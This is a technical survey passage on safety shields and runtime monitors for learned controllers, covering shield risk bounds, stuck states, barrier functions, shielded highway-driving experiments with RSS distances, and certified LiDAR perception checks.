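Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, proved a bound for whole runs. Suppose an absolute shield with limit λ receives the true state, the system starts in a state where the shield allows some action, and it never reaches a stuck state, which is a state where the shield allows no action at all. Then the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n′ steps is at most

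1 − (1 − λ)^n′

The core of the proof is that an allowed action has a risk of at most λ, so the probability that the very next state is unsafe is also at most λ. The system therefore reaches a state that is not unsafe with probability at least 1 − λ. It is not stuck there either, so the shield allows at least one action and the same argument applies again. After n′ steps, the probability of having stayed safe is at least (1 − λ)^n′. The lookahead n does not appear in the bound because the argument uses only the next step.

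A risk limit that looks strict for one action can be weak over a whole journey. With λ = 0.01, the bound for a locomotive that decides once a second is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, after 20 seconds. To keep the bound below 1% for a ten-minute trip, λ would have to be about 1 in 60,000.

A real controller may do much better than the bound, but no smaller bound holds for every system. Scarbro and colleagues show this with a system that can repeat an action that causes an accident with probability λ and otherwise changes nothing. After each safe use, the system could avoid all further risk by never repeating the action. The action's risk is therefore exactly λ at any lookahead, and the shield allows it every time.

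A shield could prevent this by remembering how much risk the system has already taken. Könighofer and colleagues consider such shields but point out that they are hard to compute and tend to be overcautious, because they restrict the system for past risks that did no harm. Forbidding the risky action would work in their example, but in other models it would leave the system no allowed action, even though a safe way to operate exists.

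### Stuck states

The theorem requires that the system never gets stuck, but the locomotive with the poor brakes can. At d = 5 and speed 2, the absolute shield allows braking because the risk of an accident is only 0.2%. One time in ten, however, the brakes fail and the locomotive arrives at d = 3, where the shield blocks every action, so the chance of getting stuck is fifty times the risk of an accident. For any λ below 19%, a run of brake failures can bring the locomotive from speed 2 into a stuck state, so the theorem does not apply.

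A lookahead that is too short can also lead to stuck states, even with perfect brakes. Suppose the top speed is 10 and the shield looks only three steps ahead. The shield lets a locomotive at speed 10 and d = 34 hold its speed, because the locomotive then has 24 cells left and covers exactly 9 + 8 + 7 = 24 in three steps of braking. In that next state, every action leads to an overrun within the lookahead, so the shield blocks them all. The locomotive needed 45 cells to stop, which a lookahead of nine steps would have detected in time. Scarbro and colleagues construct a model in which an allowed action leads to a stuck state with probability arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no general bound below 1 on the probability of getting stuck.

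They consider it reasonable to end autonomous operation in a stuck state if the system can abort or hand over to a person, and recommend estimating before deployment how often this will happen. Another solution is to take the least risky action available, although its risk may be above λ. This is usually right for a locomotive, which should brake at d = 4. The argument behind the theorem still limits the chance of an accident before the system first gets stuck, but a figure for the whole journey must also include accidents that happen afterwards.

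### Continuous models

When speed and position can take any value, there is no finite list of states to work through. The train model of Feng and colleagues uses differential dynamic logic, in which one formula can contain both a control program and the differential equations of the train's motion. The statement to prove has the form

Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe

It means that if the train starts in a state that satisfies Init, then Safe holds after any number of control cycles. In each cycle, the control program Ctrl picks an action, and the train then moves according to the equations in Plant for at most T seconds. Ctrl may always brake, and it may accelerate if enough track remains according to the inequality from the previous section. When both actions are allowed, Ctrl does not specify which one to take, so a proof for this program covers any learned controller that takes only actions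 Ctrl allows.

The inequality then serves as the shield. A monitor evaluates it in each cycle, and if the inequality does not hold when the learned controller commands acceleration, the monitor brakes instead. The check takes a few multiplications and needs no stored table. The train in this model always has an allowed action, because the program allows braking in every state.

The invariant from the previous section, x + v²/2B ≤ e (the train can still stop by the point e), takes the place of the winning region and resembles the condition d ≥ v(v − 1)/2 from the cell model. A program can find the winning region of a finite model automatically, but a person usually has to propose the invariant for a continuous proof. If the proposed invariant covers too few states, the shield is still safe but brakes earlier than necessary.

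Control barrier functions are another common method. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive only where the system is safe, and the shield then limits how fast h may fall. For the train, h can be the spare distance e − x − v²/2B. The rule is that h may fall at a rate of at most γh, where γ is a constant, so the permitted rate shrinks to nothing as the spare distance runs out. Working out the derivative gives an upper limit on the acceleration a:

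a ≤ B(γh/v − 1)

With a speed of 5 metres per second, a braking rate of 0.5 metres per second squared and γ = 0.2 per second (again invented figures), the locomotive may no longer accelerate at 50 metres from the signal, must brake at half strength at 37.5 metres and must brake fully at 25 metres. A braking shield that compares only two options would switch between them at a single point. The barrier function makes the intervention gradual, but it also starts earlier. The rule must hold at every instant, so a controller that acts once a second needs an additional margin.

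Könighofer and colleagues also list methods that divide the continuous space into cells, so that the finite computation can be used, and methods that enclose all reachable positions in simple geometric shapes.

### How large the computation becomes

The computation time grows in proportion to the size of the model, but the model grows very fast as objects are added. With 100 positions and three speeds, the locomotive has 300 states. Adding one person who can stand in any of 100 cells raises that to 30,000, and adding a second person raises it to 3 million.

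The designer can first remove from the model everything that has no effect on safety. Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase. A full model of one maze has about 10⁵⁰ states because it must record which dots remain. Removing the dots, which do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, leaves about 10¹² states.

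That is still too many to check at once. The team therefore looked only ten steps ahead, computed the shield piece by piece and treated each ghost separately, which left about a million states in each model. The times below are for a single processor core.

| Maze size | Ghosts | Runs of the model checker | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 5,912 | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 5,841 | 18 minutes |
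| 17 × 10 | 3 | 51,732 | 61 minutes |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 269,426 | 5.5 hours |

These shortcuts have drawbacks. With three or four ghosts, a ten-step lookahead was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player, and in the largest maze the player won no games with or without the shield. Treating the ghosts separately can also understate the risk. The calculation for one ghost may assume that the player escapes left while the calculation for another assumes that it escapes right, but the player cannot do both. The same problem would arise for a vehicle with a person on each side.

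### Computing before or during operation

Jansen and colleagues computed their shield offline, before the system ran, and stored the results in a table. An online shield computes risks while the system runs, and only for states the system may soon reach. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) tried this on a two-player version of the game Snake, where a snake can change direction only at crossings.

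When the snake enters a corridor, the program builds a small MDP with every position the other snake might reach before the first snake gets to the next crossing. It then calculates the risk of each exit from that crossing in time for the snake's arrival. If the other snake commits to a direction before then, the program can rule out some of those positions and update the risks.

The team timed 200 computations for each lookahead. Every computation took less than a second for lookaheads of up to 17 steps. At 20 steps, the average was still below a second, but the slowest took about 3 seconds. Near 30 steps, the average exceeded 10 seconds. Computation time grows exponentially with the lookahead, but the size of the map has little effect because the calculation ignores distant parts. For comparison, the team reports that the offline Pac-Man shield took about 6 hours to compute with a lookahead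 of 10 steps, although that was a different game with more opponents.

Online shielding has no guaranteed maximum computing time, so a system that reaches a decision point before the result is ready must be able to wait, as a warehouse robot can but an aircraft cannot. The method is also unsuitable for systems that must decide at every step, because they have no time to compute between decisions. A locomotive could use an online shield to choose between routes, but its braking decisions need a stored table or a formula.

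Online computation can also account for changes, such as a closed track, as soon as the model includes them. Feng and colleagues point out that most online methods guarantee safety only up to a limited lookahead. Their own adaptive shield relies on a proof completed entirely offline.

### Tools

Tempest, which extends the model checker Storm, is the main tool for probabilistic shields. Pranger and Könighofer (2026) write in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that they know of no other tool that computes shields for probabilistic models. The model checkers PRISM and PRISM-games can find a safest strategy, but that strategy specifies only one action for each state, and neither program has a built-in way to export all the acceptable actions.

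Tempest reads models in the PRISM language. The locomotive with the poor brakes looks like this:

```
mdp
module locomotive
  d : [-2..20] init 20;    // cells to the signal
  v : [0..2]   init 0;     // speed
  [hold]   d>=0       -> (d'=d-v);
  [faster] d>=0 & v<2 -> (v'=v+1) & (d'=d-v-1);
  [brake]  d>=0 & v>0 -> 0.9 : (v'=v-1) & (d'=d-v+1)
                       + 0.1 : (d'=d-v);
  [over]   d<0        -> true;
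endmodule
label "overrun" = d<0;
```

The query `Pmin=? [ F<=11 "overrun" ]` computes the smallest probability of an overrun within eleven steps, one for the action itself and ten for the lookahead.

Until recently, users had to read Tempest's output tables into their own programs. Pranger and Könighofer wrote a Python library, TempestPy, that calculates all the risks once and stores them. The user then sets an absolute threshold and can change it without repeating the calculation. If no action meets the threshold, a shield that restricts the choices in advance falls back to the least risky ones. The user must also supply a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For a grid game this may only mean copying coordinates, but for a real machine it includes perception. For a set of grid-world test environments, Pranger and Könighofer generate the model automatically,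 so it matches the environment by construction.

The paper also improves the calculation for models that include both chance and an opponent. Model checkers often approximate the true risk in steps. If they stop too soon, the value they return can be too low, and the shield then allows an action it should block. The improved calculation uses methods that guarantee the result.

TempestPy still stores every state individually, and Pranger and Könighofer acknowledge that this limits it to small state spaces. They plan to add symbolic model checking, which represents large sets of states with compact formulas. Using TempestPy for the shunting yard would also require translating the KI-LOK models from B into the PRISM language.

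## Placing the shield between the controller and the machine

A shield with a list of allowed actions can intervene before or after the controller decides. In the braking example, the only allowed new speed for a locomotive at speed 2 and two cells from the signal is 1. The shield can offer the controller only that speed, or it can let the controller choose freely and change a 2 to a 1. Könighofer and colleagues call it pre-shielding when the shield offers only safe actions and post-shielding when it replaces an unsafe choice.

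### What the controller must be able to do

A menu shield works only with a controller that can choose from a restricted set of actions. A neural network that scores every action can do this easily, because a program can remove the forbidden actions and pick the highest-scoring one left. Common learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation and deep Q-learning have "masked" versions that take the list of forbidden actions as an extra input. Könighofer and colleagues warn that a menu shield can be hard to fit to an algorithm that has no masked version.

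An overwriting shield only needs access to the commands sent to the motors and brakes, so it also works with a third-party controller or a human operator. But it has to choose the replacement itself, and the list of safe actions doesn't show which one best fits the controller's goal. For example, an emergency stop and a slight drop in speed may both be safe. The shield can pick the safe action most similar to the blocked one. If the controller ranks its actions, the shield can take the highest-ranked safe one, which gives the same result as offering the controller a menu of safe actions.

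### Training with the shield switched on

A shield that is active during training prevents accidents but also changes what the controller learns. Suppose a locomotive's controller proposes holding speed near a stop signal. An overwriting shield brakes instead, and the controller receives a reward for stopping in the right place. If the training program credits that reward to the proposed action, the controller learns to hold speed near stop signals. Könighofer and colleagues therefore advise crediting the reward to the action that the shield carried out. A menu shield avoids the problem because the controller picks the action that the machine executes.

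Shielding often speeds up learning. In one demonstration, a simulated drone delivered packages while the model assumed that a second drone was trying to ram it. With a menu shield, the learning drone never collided and learned the task in a fraction of the time it needed without one, because the shield handled the hard part of the task, which was avoiding the other drone. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions.

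A strict shield can also hinder learning, because it keeps the controller out of states it would have learned from. In the windy delivery task from the previous section, the drone learned faster and earned more reward with a shield that allowed a 3% or 5% risk than with no shield or with one that allowed no risk.

A controller that has always had a shield may never learn to avoid danger by itself, so an engineer cannot safely remove the shield later. In the highway experiments described below, Vu trained the controllers without a shield so that they would learn from the consequences of bad driving, and added the shield only afterwards. Training without a shield is too dangerous on a real road, so it has to be done in a simulator.

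### Giving control back

An overwriting shield should interfere as briefly as possible, since the controller may be pursuing goals that the shield's model leaves out. After an unsafe command, the k-stabilizing shields of 2015 deviate from the controller's commands for at most k consecutive steps, provided that no second unsafe command arrives during those steps. If one does, the shield keeps the system safe but no longer limits the length of its deviations.

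For some systems no such k exists. *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a surveillance drone that must leave a restricted zone within two time steps. An operator orders it to wait at waypoint 12, inside the zone, and the shield sends it out to waypoint 15. The planning software still records the drone at waypoint 12, so it next commands the drone to fly to waypoint 13, which has no direct connection from 15. The shield can only send the drone to waypoint 14, on the way. If the operator then orders it back to 12, the planned route again doesn't match the drone's real position, and the shield has to deviate again. Some series of orders can keep the planned and real positions from ever matching.

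An admissible shield gives a weaker guarantee. If the deviation can be limited regardless of what the controller does, the shield achieves the smallest possible limit. If it can't, the shield picks a correction that allows the deviation to end as soon as possible if the next commands happen to help. For example, when the drone is at waypoint 14 and the planner has it at 13, an order to wait at 13 is enough, because the drone flies there and the two positions agree again. Such an order will probably come, since operators and planners are not trying to defeat the shield. An admissible shield can also recover if more unsafe commands arrive before the deviation ends.

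To end a deviation, the shield must determine which state the controller is working from. After an unsafe command, it keeps the set of states the controller would be in if it had given a safe command instead, and narrows this set as further commands arrive. Computing the shield requires solving two games. The safety game from the previous section finds the corrections that keep the system safe, and a second game selects the ones that end each deviation. Because the shield tracks sets of states, the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the specification. For a map of 15 waypoints, the computation took 12 seconds when the only rule was that the drone must follow the connections between waypoints, and 690 seconds when the drone also had to return home on a low battery. The timed runs combine at most four of the six rules in the example.

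This difficulty arises with controllers that keep their own record of where the machine is. A controller that reads the current state at every step, like the highway agents below, has no outdated record to correct, so the shield stops overriding it as soon as it proposes an allowed action.

### Choosing the fallback action

The right fallback for a road vehicle depends on where the danger is. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), describes a car on a single lane with one other car. The fallback is to brake if the other car is in front and to accelerate if it is behind, since braking would then bring the two closer together. The paper proves the two cases separately. The two fallbacks would contradict each other if one car were close in front and another close behind.

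The designer also has to decide what happens when no action is safe. Könighofer and colleagues point out that no shield can be computed in this case, and that the practical remedy is to lower the safety requirement if possible. In Vu's highway models, slowing down is the default when all other actions are unsafe. The program therefore always returns an action, but that action may still be unsafe, because a car with other vehicles close on every side cannot keep a safe distance whatever it does.

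A fallback must also have the effect in practice that the model predicts. In the first highway experiment, one of the two shielded agents still crashed, almost always because a "slow down" command did not slow the car.

### Following distance and delay

Between a decision and its effect, the world moves on. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed for self-driving cars, builds this delay into a minimum following distance. RSS has five rules, on following distance, cutting in, right of way, limited visibility and avoiding crashes. The following-distance rule assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and that the car behind goes on accelerating until it responds. The minimum gap is

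d = v_r·ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_r + aρ)²/2β_min − v_f²/2β_max

or zero if this comes out negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the greatest acceleration of the rear car, β_min is the gentlest braking the rear car may apply once it responds, and β_max is the hardest braking of the front car. The first three terms also appeared in the rule for a train that must stop before a fixed point. In RSS, that point is wherever the front car would come to rest.

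Suppose the rear car travels at 30 m/s and the front car at 25 m/s. During its 1-second response time, the rear car accelerates at the maximum 2 m/s², covering 31 metres and reaching 32 m/s. It then brakes at 4 m/s² and needs another 128 metres to stop, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops in 39 metres. The minimum gap is 31 + 128 − 39, or about 120 metres.

Much of that distance is needed because the rear car's braking is uncertain. If the rear car were certain to brake at 8 m/s² as well, 56 metres would be enough. A longer response time also widens the gap, from 120 to 169 metres if it rises to 2 seconds. The response time runs from an event on the road to a change in the car's motion, so it includes waiting for the next observation, running the perception software and the shield, and building up brake pressure. In this example, an extra 0.2 seconds of computing adds about 10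 metres.

### A learned driver on a simulated highway

Vu tested shields on agents in highway-env, a public simulator in which a program drives one car among others. The road has three lanes, and once a second the agent chooses whether to change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or hold its speed. Vu, Dunkelau and Leuschel published the first experiment in 2024, and Vu reported a second in the dissertation.

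The formal model, written in B, stores the position, speed and acceleration of every vehicle and has one operation for each action. The guards of these operations form the shield. Simplified, the operation for going faster looks like this:

```
FASTER =
  PRE    no other vehicle is in the car's path with its
         centre less than 45 metres ahead
  THEN   crash     := true or false
         positions := any values
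         speed     := any value at least (old speed − 0.05),
                      unless there was a crash
  END
```

The model measures the 45 metres between vehicle centres, and each vehicle is 5 metres long, so the actual gap is 40 metres. Holding speed requires a gap of 30 metres. The shield blocks a lane change if a vehicle on that side is within 10 metres in either direction, if a slower one is up to 30 metres ahead, or if a faster one is up to 20 metres behind. It blocks slowing down only when the gap is under 10 metres and a lane change is possible, so at least one action is always allowed.

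The simulator SimB synchronizes the agent with the model. Each second, the agent's observation of the road goes to ProB, which updates the model's variables and checks that the last action had the effect the model describes. ProB then acts as a menu shield by evaluating the five guards and returning the actions whose guards hold. The agent picks the returned action with the highest predicted long-term reward, and highway-env carries it out. SimB ran 1,000 simulations per setting, each lasting 60 seconds or until a crash, and averaged the results.

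The team trained two agents by deep Q-learning, each in about 15 minutes. The Base agent used the simulator's default rewards, with a penalty of 1 for a collision and bonuses for speed and for driving in the right-hand lane. For the Higher Penalty agent, the team doubled the collision penalty and the right-hand lane bonus.

| Agent | Shield | Runs with a collision | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) |
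|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 54.6% | 23.37 | 876 |
| Base | fixed distances | 8.2% | 21.49 | 1,213 |
| Higher Penalty | none | 21.5% | 21.14 | 1,117 |
| Higher Penalty | fixed distances | 2.6% | 20.95 | 1,238 |

The shield reduced collisions by more than 80% for both agents. The shielded Base agent crashed less often than the unshielded Higher Penalty agent while driving slightly faster, so here the shield improved safety more than the heavier penalty did. The shielded cars covered more distance mainly because they crashed less often, and a crash ends the run.

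### What the remaining collisions revealed

SimB records each run, so the team could replay the crashes step by step. In almost all the remaining crashes of the Higher Penalty agent, the car was approaching a slower vehicle while executing the command to slow down. The simulator's default settings offered target speeds of only 20, 25 and 30 m/s. The guards treated slowing down as the safe default, but at 20 m/s the command had no effect, and the car drove into any slower vehicle.

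Lowering the minimum to 19 m/s did not help much. The car sometimes fell behind all the other traffic and finished the run without collisions on an empty road. In one run out of 1,000, the agent's car and another vehicle moved into the middle lane from opposite sides at the same time. The guards check other vehicles' positions and speeds, but not whether they are about to change lanes.

For the second experiment, Vu allowed target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s in steps of 5, adjusted the speed reward and trained new agents. Leuschel wrote a new shield that replaces the fixed distances with the RSS following-distance formula. The shield permits a lane change that violates the required distance only when the gap ahead is already too short and shrinking while the gap in the other lane is growing. Vu also trained an adversarial agent, with rewards for driving fast, changing lanes and colliding.

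| Agent | Shield | Runs with a collision | Average speed (m/s) | Average distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | none | 7.0% | 21.00 | 1,219 |
| Base | fixed distances | 0.1% | 20.83 | 1,246 |
| Base | RSS | 0% | 20.80 | 1,246 |
| Higher Penalty | none | 2.0% | 20.66 | 1,224 |
| Higher Penalty | fixed distances | 0.1% | 20.59 | 1,232 |
| Higher Penalty | RSS | 0% | 20.56 | 1,231 |
| Adversarial | none | 99.5% | not reported | not reported |
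| Adversarial | fixed distances | 76.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Adversarial | RSS | 1.3% | not reported | not reported |

With the ability to brake properly and the new rewards, the unshielded Base agent crashed about as rarely as the shielded one had in the first experiment.

For the two ordinary agents, the shields differ by one crash in 1,000 runs, which is no evidence that RSS is better, as Vu acknowledges. Zero crashes in 1,000 runs also doesn't show that crashes are impossible. The runs total less than 17 hours of driving, and even a true crash rate of 3 in 1,000 would produce no crashes about one time in twenty.

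The two shields perform clearly differently with the adversarial agent. A shield is supposed to keep any controller safe, and a careful driver hardly tests it. A fixed gap of 40 metres is ample at low speed, but at 40 m/s the car covers it in one second. The RSS distance grows with speed, and using it instead of the fixed gap cuts the adversarial agent's crash rate from 76.1% to 1.3%.

Most of the crashes left under RSS happened at top speed. Vu attributes them to cases in which "the braking distance is less than the perception distance", but presumably meant the reverse, since a car that can see further than its braking distance has room to stop. At 40 m/s, a car that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 160 metres to stop, plus another 40 for every second before it starts braking. The RSS formula can require a gap longer than the distance at which the agent notices other vehicles, and a shield cannot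 keep a safe distance from a car that is missing from its input. RSS has a separate rule for limited visibility, but Leuschel's model contains only the rule on following distance. Adding a speed limit based on how far the car can see would be an obvious next step.

Vu recommends a cycle of simulating, replaying the crashes, improving the guards and simulating again. This cycle is an effective way to find mistakes, but it finds only those that the simulated traffic and the chosen agents trigger.

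### Model checking and proof on the same highway

The experiments led to a public challenge at ABZ 2025, a conference on formal methods, where other groups applied their own techniques to the highway driving problem. In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in Autonomous Driving Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) replaced the handwritten guards with a model checker that runs during the drive. The agent ranks its actions by preference. The model checker goes through them in that order, starting each search from the current traffic and looking for a way the action could break the safety rule before the next check. The car takes the first action that passes. Limiting the search to the current situation and a single cycle keeps it fast.

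The rule is that the time to collision with any other vehicle must never fall below 2 seconds, a threshold taken from Japanese and United Nations guidelines. Time to collision is usually the gap divided by the closing speed. For a car at 30 m/s behind one at 25 m/s, 2 seconds means a gap of only 10 metres, compared with 120 metres in the RSS example. If both cars drive at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite however close they are. The rule therefore protects the car only to the extent that the model includes sudden braking by the front car, and a search that looks ahead only to the next check can still lead into a state with no safe action. Tran and colleagues report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of efficiency, but their summary includes no figures.

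Prebet and colleagues instead did the main work before the drive, using KeYmaera X to prove that a car on a single lane never hits the car in front, however long the trip, provided it starts with enough room and follows a rule. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within fixed bounds. When the car would still be moving at the next decision, the rule is the RSS formula with the proposed acceleration in place of the greatest possible one. With the figures from the RSS example, the car may speed up if the gap is at least 120 metres and hold its speed if the gap is at least 103 metres. Below that it has to brake, and below 73 metres even immediate braking may not prevent a crash.

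The theorem covers every controller that follows the rule, but the neural networks did not follow it. For the first network, a verification tool searched all relevant inputs and in 3.6 hours found 14,917 regions that contained unsafe choices. Simulating an example from each region produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Cars in the simulated traffic rarely brake hard, so the network had never learned to allow for it.

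The team then placed the proven rule around this network and ran 1,000 simulations in which the front car braked hard. Every run began in a state from which braking could still prevent a crash. The network alone crashed in 99.6% of the runs. It never crashed with an overwriting monitor or with a menu shield, and its average reward was 16.47 with either one, compared with 5.44 unguarded. The only reported difference between them is that the menu shield let the car hold its speed in 6.3% of time steps, while the overwriting monitor never did.

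A second network, trained with frequent emergency stops, had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car. The verification tool still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulating them produced 8,713 crashes with the front car braking. Avoiding crashes in random tests is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe in rare situations.

The work also uncovered mismatches between the simulator and its specification. In the settings supplied with the challenge, which use the same speed steps as Vu's second experiment, the command to slow down lowers a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s therefore gets a new target of 15 m/s and speeds up. Prebet and colleagues changed the settings so that each command sets the acceleration directly. Even then, a few simulated cars crashed despite braking at once, which the proof rules out. The simulator's time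 steps were too coarse, and these crashes disappeared with finer ones.

### What a shield costs

Shields slowed the cars only slightly on the highway, despite the common objection that they make a machine too slow or too cautious to be useful. The fixed-distance shield slowed the reckless Base agent of the first experiment by 8%. In every other comparison with an ordinary agent, the loss of speed was 1% or less, and the shielded cars always covered more distance on average.

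These figures may make the shields look better than they are, since an unshielded car that crashes covers no more distance in that run. Neither Vu nor Prebet and colleagues report how the shields' effect on distance changes with traffic density. On a busy motorway, other drivers would move into a gap of 120 metres, and the shield would have to slow the car each time to reopen it.

How much a shield reduces performance also depends on how much risk the designer accepts. In the windy delivery task, only the shield that allowed no risk lowered the drone's final reward.

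Computing time can be the larger drawback. In *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured it for five agents that steer around obstacles on a plane. The agents' collision rates were 0.2% to 0.6% without the shield and zero with it, and the shield overrode 5% to 11% of their actions. But it had to check every action, which made the system 31 to 40 times slower. If the network alone took a hypothetical one millisecond, a shielded decision would take up to 40. That would hardly matter for a car that decides once a second, but it would be too slow for a drone that adjusts its motors every few milliseconds. The computing time also depends on the kind of shield, since a formula such as the RSS distance takes only a few multiplications.

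Corsi and colleagues propose running the shield only on inputs for which the network has not been proven safe. Before deployment, a program divides the possible inputs into regions and uses random samples to estimate which are safe. A verification tool then tries to prove that the network never outputs an unsafe action anywhere in those regions.

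## Designing a perception certificate and its checker

A shield assumes the reported state is true, so the certificate checker tests that state before the shield uses it. The design comes from certified control, an approach by Jackson and colleagues that relies on answers being easier to check than to find. For example, it is hard to determine whether two large networks of points and lines have the same structure. But if a program reports a match and supplies a list pairing each point of one network with a point of the other, a few lines of code can confirm it.

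If the program reports that the two structures differ, it has no such list to supply, and checking the result seems to require trying every possible pairing. Jackson and colleagues mention this case as a limit of their approach. Perception has a similar limit, since a network that reports no signal can supply no evidence for that output.

### What a certificate contains

In certified control, the main controller assembles the certificate as a by-product of its normal work. The certificate contains the proposed action, such as driving on at the current speed, and the sensor data that support it. It may also contain an interpretation of the data, such as the position of the lane lines in a camera image. The engineers write the check at design time and argue that an action is safe whenever its certificate passes. The approach requires a controller that produces intermediate results, which a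 single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not.

The sensors sign their data cryptographically, so the controller can select readings but cannot change or invent them. Each signature also covers a timestamp, so the controller cannot reuse old readings. Richmond (2020), in *"Certified Control" Safety Architecture for Autonomous Vehicles*, timed several signature schemes on 100 LiDAR points. A simple scheme, in which the scanner and the checker share a secret key, took 1.4 milliseconds to sign and verify the points. RSA, a common public-key method, took 506 milliseconds, ten times the interval between scans. The LiDAR experiments described below ran without signatures.

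### Three demands on a monitor

Jackson and colleagues require a runtime monitor to be verifiable, tolerant and sensitive. A verifiable monitor is small and simple enough to prove correct or test exhaustively. A tolerant monitor intervenes only when the proposed action is actually dangerous. A sensitive monitor prevents accidents over a wide range of typical conditions, and it must prevent avoidable collisions rather than just make them less severe.

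Any one of these properties is easy to achieve alone. For example, a monitor can be perfectly sensitive by never letting the car move, or perfectly tolerant by never intervening. Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, sometimes brakes too late, so it is not sensitive. Systems that apply the RSS rules can be both tolerant and sensitive, but they use the car's full perception software, which nobody can verify.

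Jackson and colleagues argue that a monitor with its own perception cannot meet all three demands in a car, using the example of the LiDAR monitor in falling snow. If the monitor brakes only when more than 10% of the points lie within the stopping distance, it misses a motorcycle that covers less than 10% of the view. If the threshold is lower, snowflakes can trigger the brakes. In certified control, the controller runs the complex snow filter, and the checker only tests the result.

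The checker then depends on the controller to produce a good certificate. If a bug prevents this, the checker blocks an action that was safe. Jackson and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop a car whose software has failed, but admit that blocking safe actions is a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

### A certificate for an empty road

Their main example is a certificate that the road ahead is clear. A LiDAR point is direct physical evidence, because the beam must have travelled unobstructed from the scanner to that point. Enough beams that reach beyond the stopping distance, close enough together, leave no room for an obstacle. The controller removes the points it takes for snowflakes and submits the rest in rows. The checker then tests three properties:

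- Distance: every point is at least the stopping distance away.
- Spread: the rows reach from one side of the lane to the other, and from the bottom to the top of the space the car needs.
- Density: the gaps between neighbouring points, and between neighbouring rows, are no larger than a fixed maximum.

Suppose the maximum gap allowed within a row is 30 centimetres and an obstacle 40 centimetres wide stands within the stopping distance. If the obstacle is tall enough to cross a row, the controller cannot hide it by choosing which genuine points to include. The obstacle blocks every beam of that row across its width, so those beams return points that are too close. If the controller includes any of these points, the certificate fails the distance test. Omitting them all, whether deliberately or because of a bad snow filter, leaves a gap at least 40 centimetres wide, and the certificate fails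 the density test.

Jackson and colleagues proved by hand that the checker's code follows its specification and that the specification rules out any obstacle larger than the permitted gaps. They also used the theorem prover Z3 to confirm the central step of the second proof for rows of fewer than 100 points. The first proof was easy partly because they required the controller to deliver the points already sorted. In an earlier version, the checker sorted the points itself, which made Python's sorting function part of the trusted base.

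The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller functions that produce the certificate. This ratio of almost 70 is a poor measure of the gap between them, because 2,064 of the 2,162 lines belong to two general-purpose libraries and the team wrote only 98 for this task. The gap is still real, since a real car's perception software would be far larger.

The team tried the checker on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car. When confetti fell in front of the car to simulate snow, the checker accepted the certificate for a clear path. The team then used thin plastic cables to simulate fallen branches and altered the controller so that it mistook them for snow. The checker rejected the certificate because of the hole the cables left. These trials show that the mechanism works, but the paper gives no error rates.

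The smallest obstacle the certificate can rule out grows with distance. Richmond gives one setting that rules out anything at least 3.5 centimetres wide at 3.7 metres, or 90 centimetres wide at 96 metres, the stopping distance at 70 miles per hour. At 96 metres, this setting would catch a car but not a motorcycle. Ruling out objects 30 centimetres wide at that distance would take about three times as many points in each row.

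The vertical spacing depends on the scanner and is harder to improve. The 16 rows of the scanner on the model car are 2 degrees apart, so at 96 metres they are more than 3 metres apart, and a whole car could fit between two of them. The proof is still correct, but using it at motorway speeds requires a scanner with more rows.

### Does a monitor need a certificate?

The LiDAR checker weakens the argument from snow. In Richmond's description, the checker ignores every point closer than the stopping distance and looks for holes in what is left. A snowflake typically blocks a beam or two and leaves a small hole, while a motorcycle blocks many neighbouring beams and leaves a large one, which the checker detects if the permitted gap is small enough. A monitor that received the raw scan could do the same without a snow filter, by discarding each close point with one comparison and then testing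 the density of the rest.

Richmond's timings suggest that this would be practical. The checker took 3.3 milliseconds on almost the whole scan, more than 25,000 points, and 0.6 milliseconds on a reduced certificate of about 70 points. It reached the same verdict both times. The 25,000 points had already passed through the controller's snow filter, so this did not directly test a monitor working alone. Still, the tolerance in this example seems to come from the density rule, with the certificate mainly saving computing time. Jackson and colleagues say that their checks are not especially novel and that what matters is how the work is divided.

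A monitor with its own perception also exists. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, pair a car's neural networks with Depth Clustering, a conventional algorithm that groups LiDAR points into obstacles. They analysed the algorithm and derived a condition under which it always detects an obstacle, of the form

y ≥ ax + b

where y is the obstacle's height, x its distance, and a and b are constants that depend on the scanner. With invented constants a = 0.002 and b = 0.02 metres, an obstacle 10 centimetres high is certain to be detected up to 40 metres away. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within 40 metres from 20 metres per second, less an allowance for reaction time. The condition therefore gives a maximum safe speed.

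The algorithm can be this simple because it does not classify obstacles. To avoid a collision, a car needs to know that something is in the way but not what it is. *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) reduces the task to two outputs, the obstacle's distance within a bounded error and a line on the road that the car must not cross. Depth Clustering processes a scan of about 170,000 points in 40 milliseconds on one processor core of an embedded computer.

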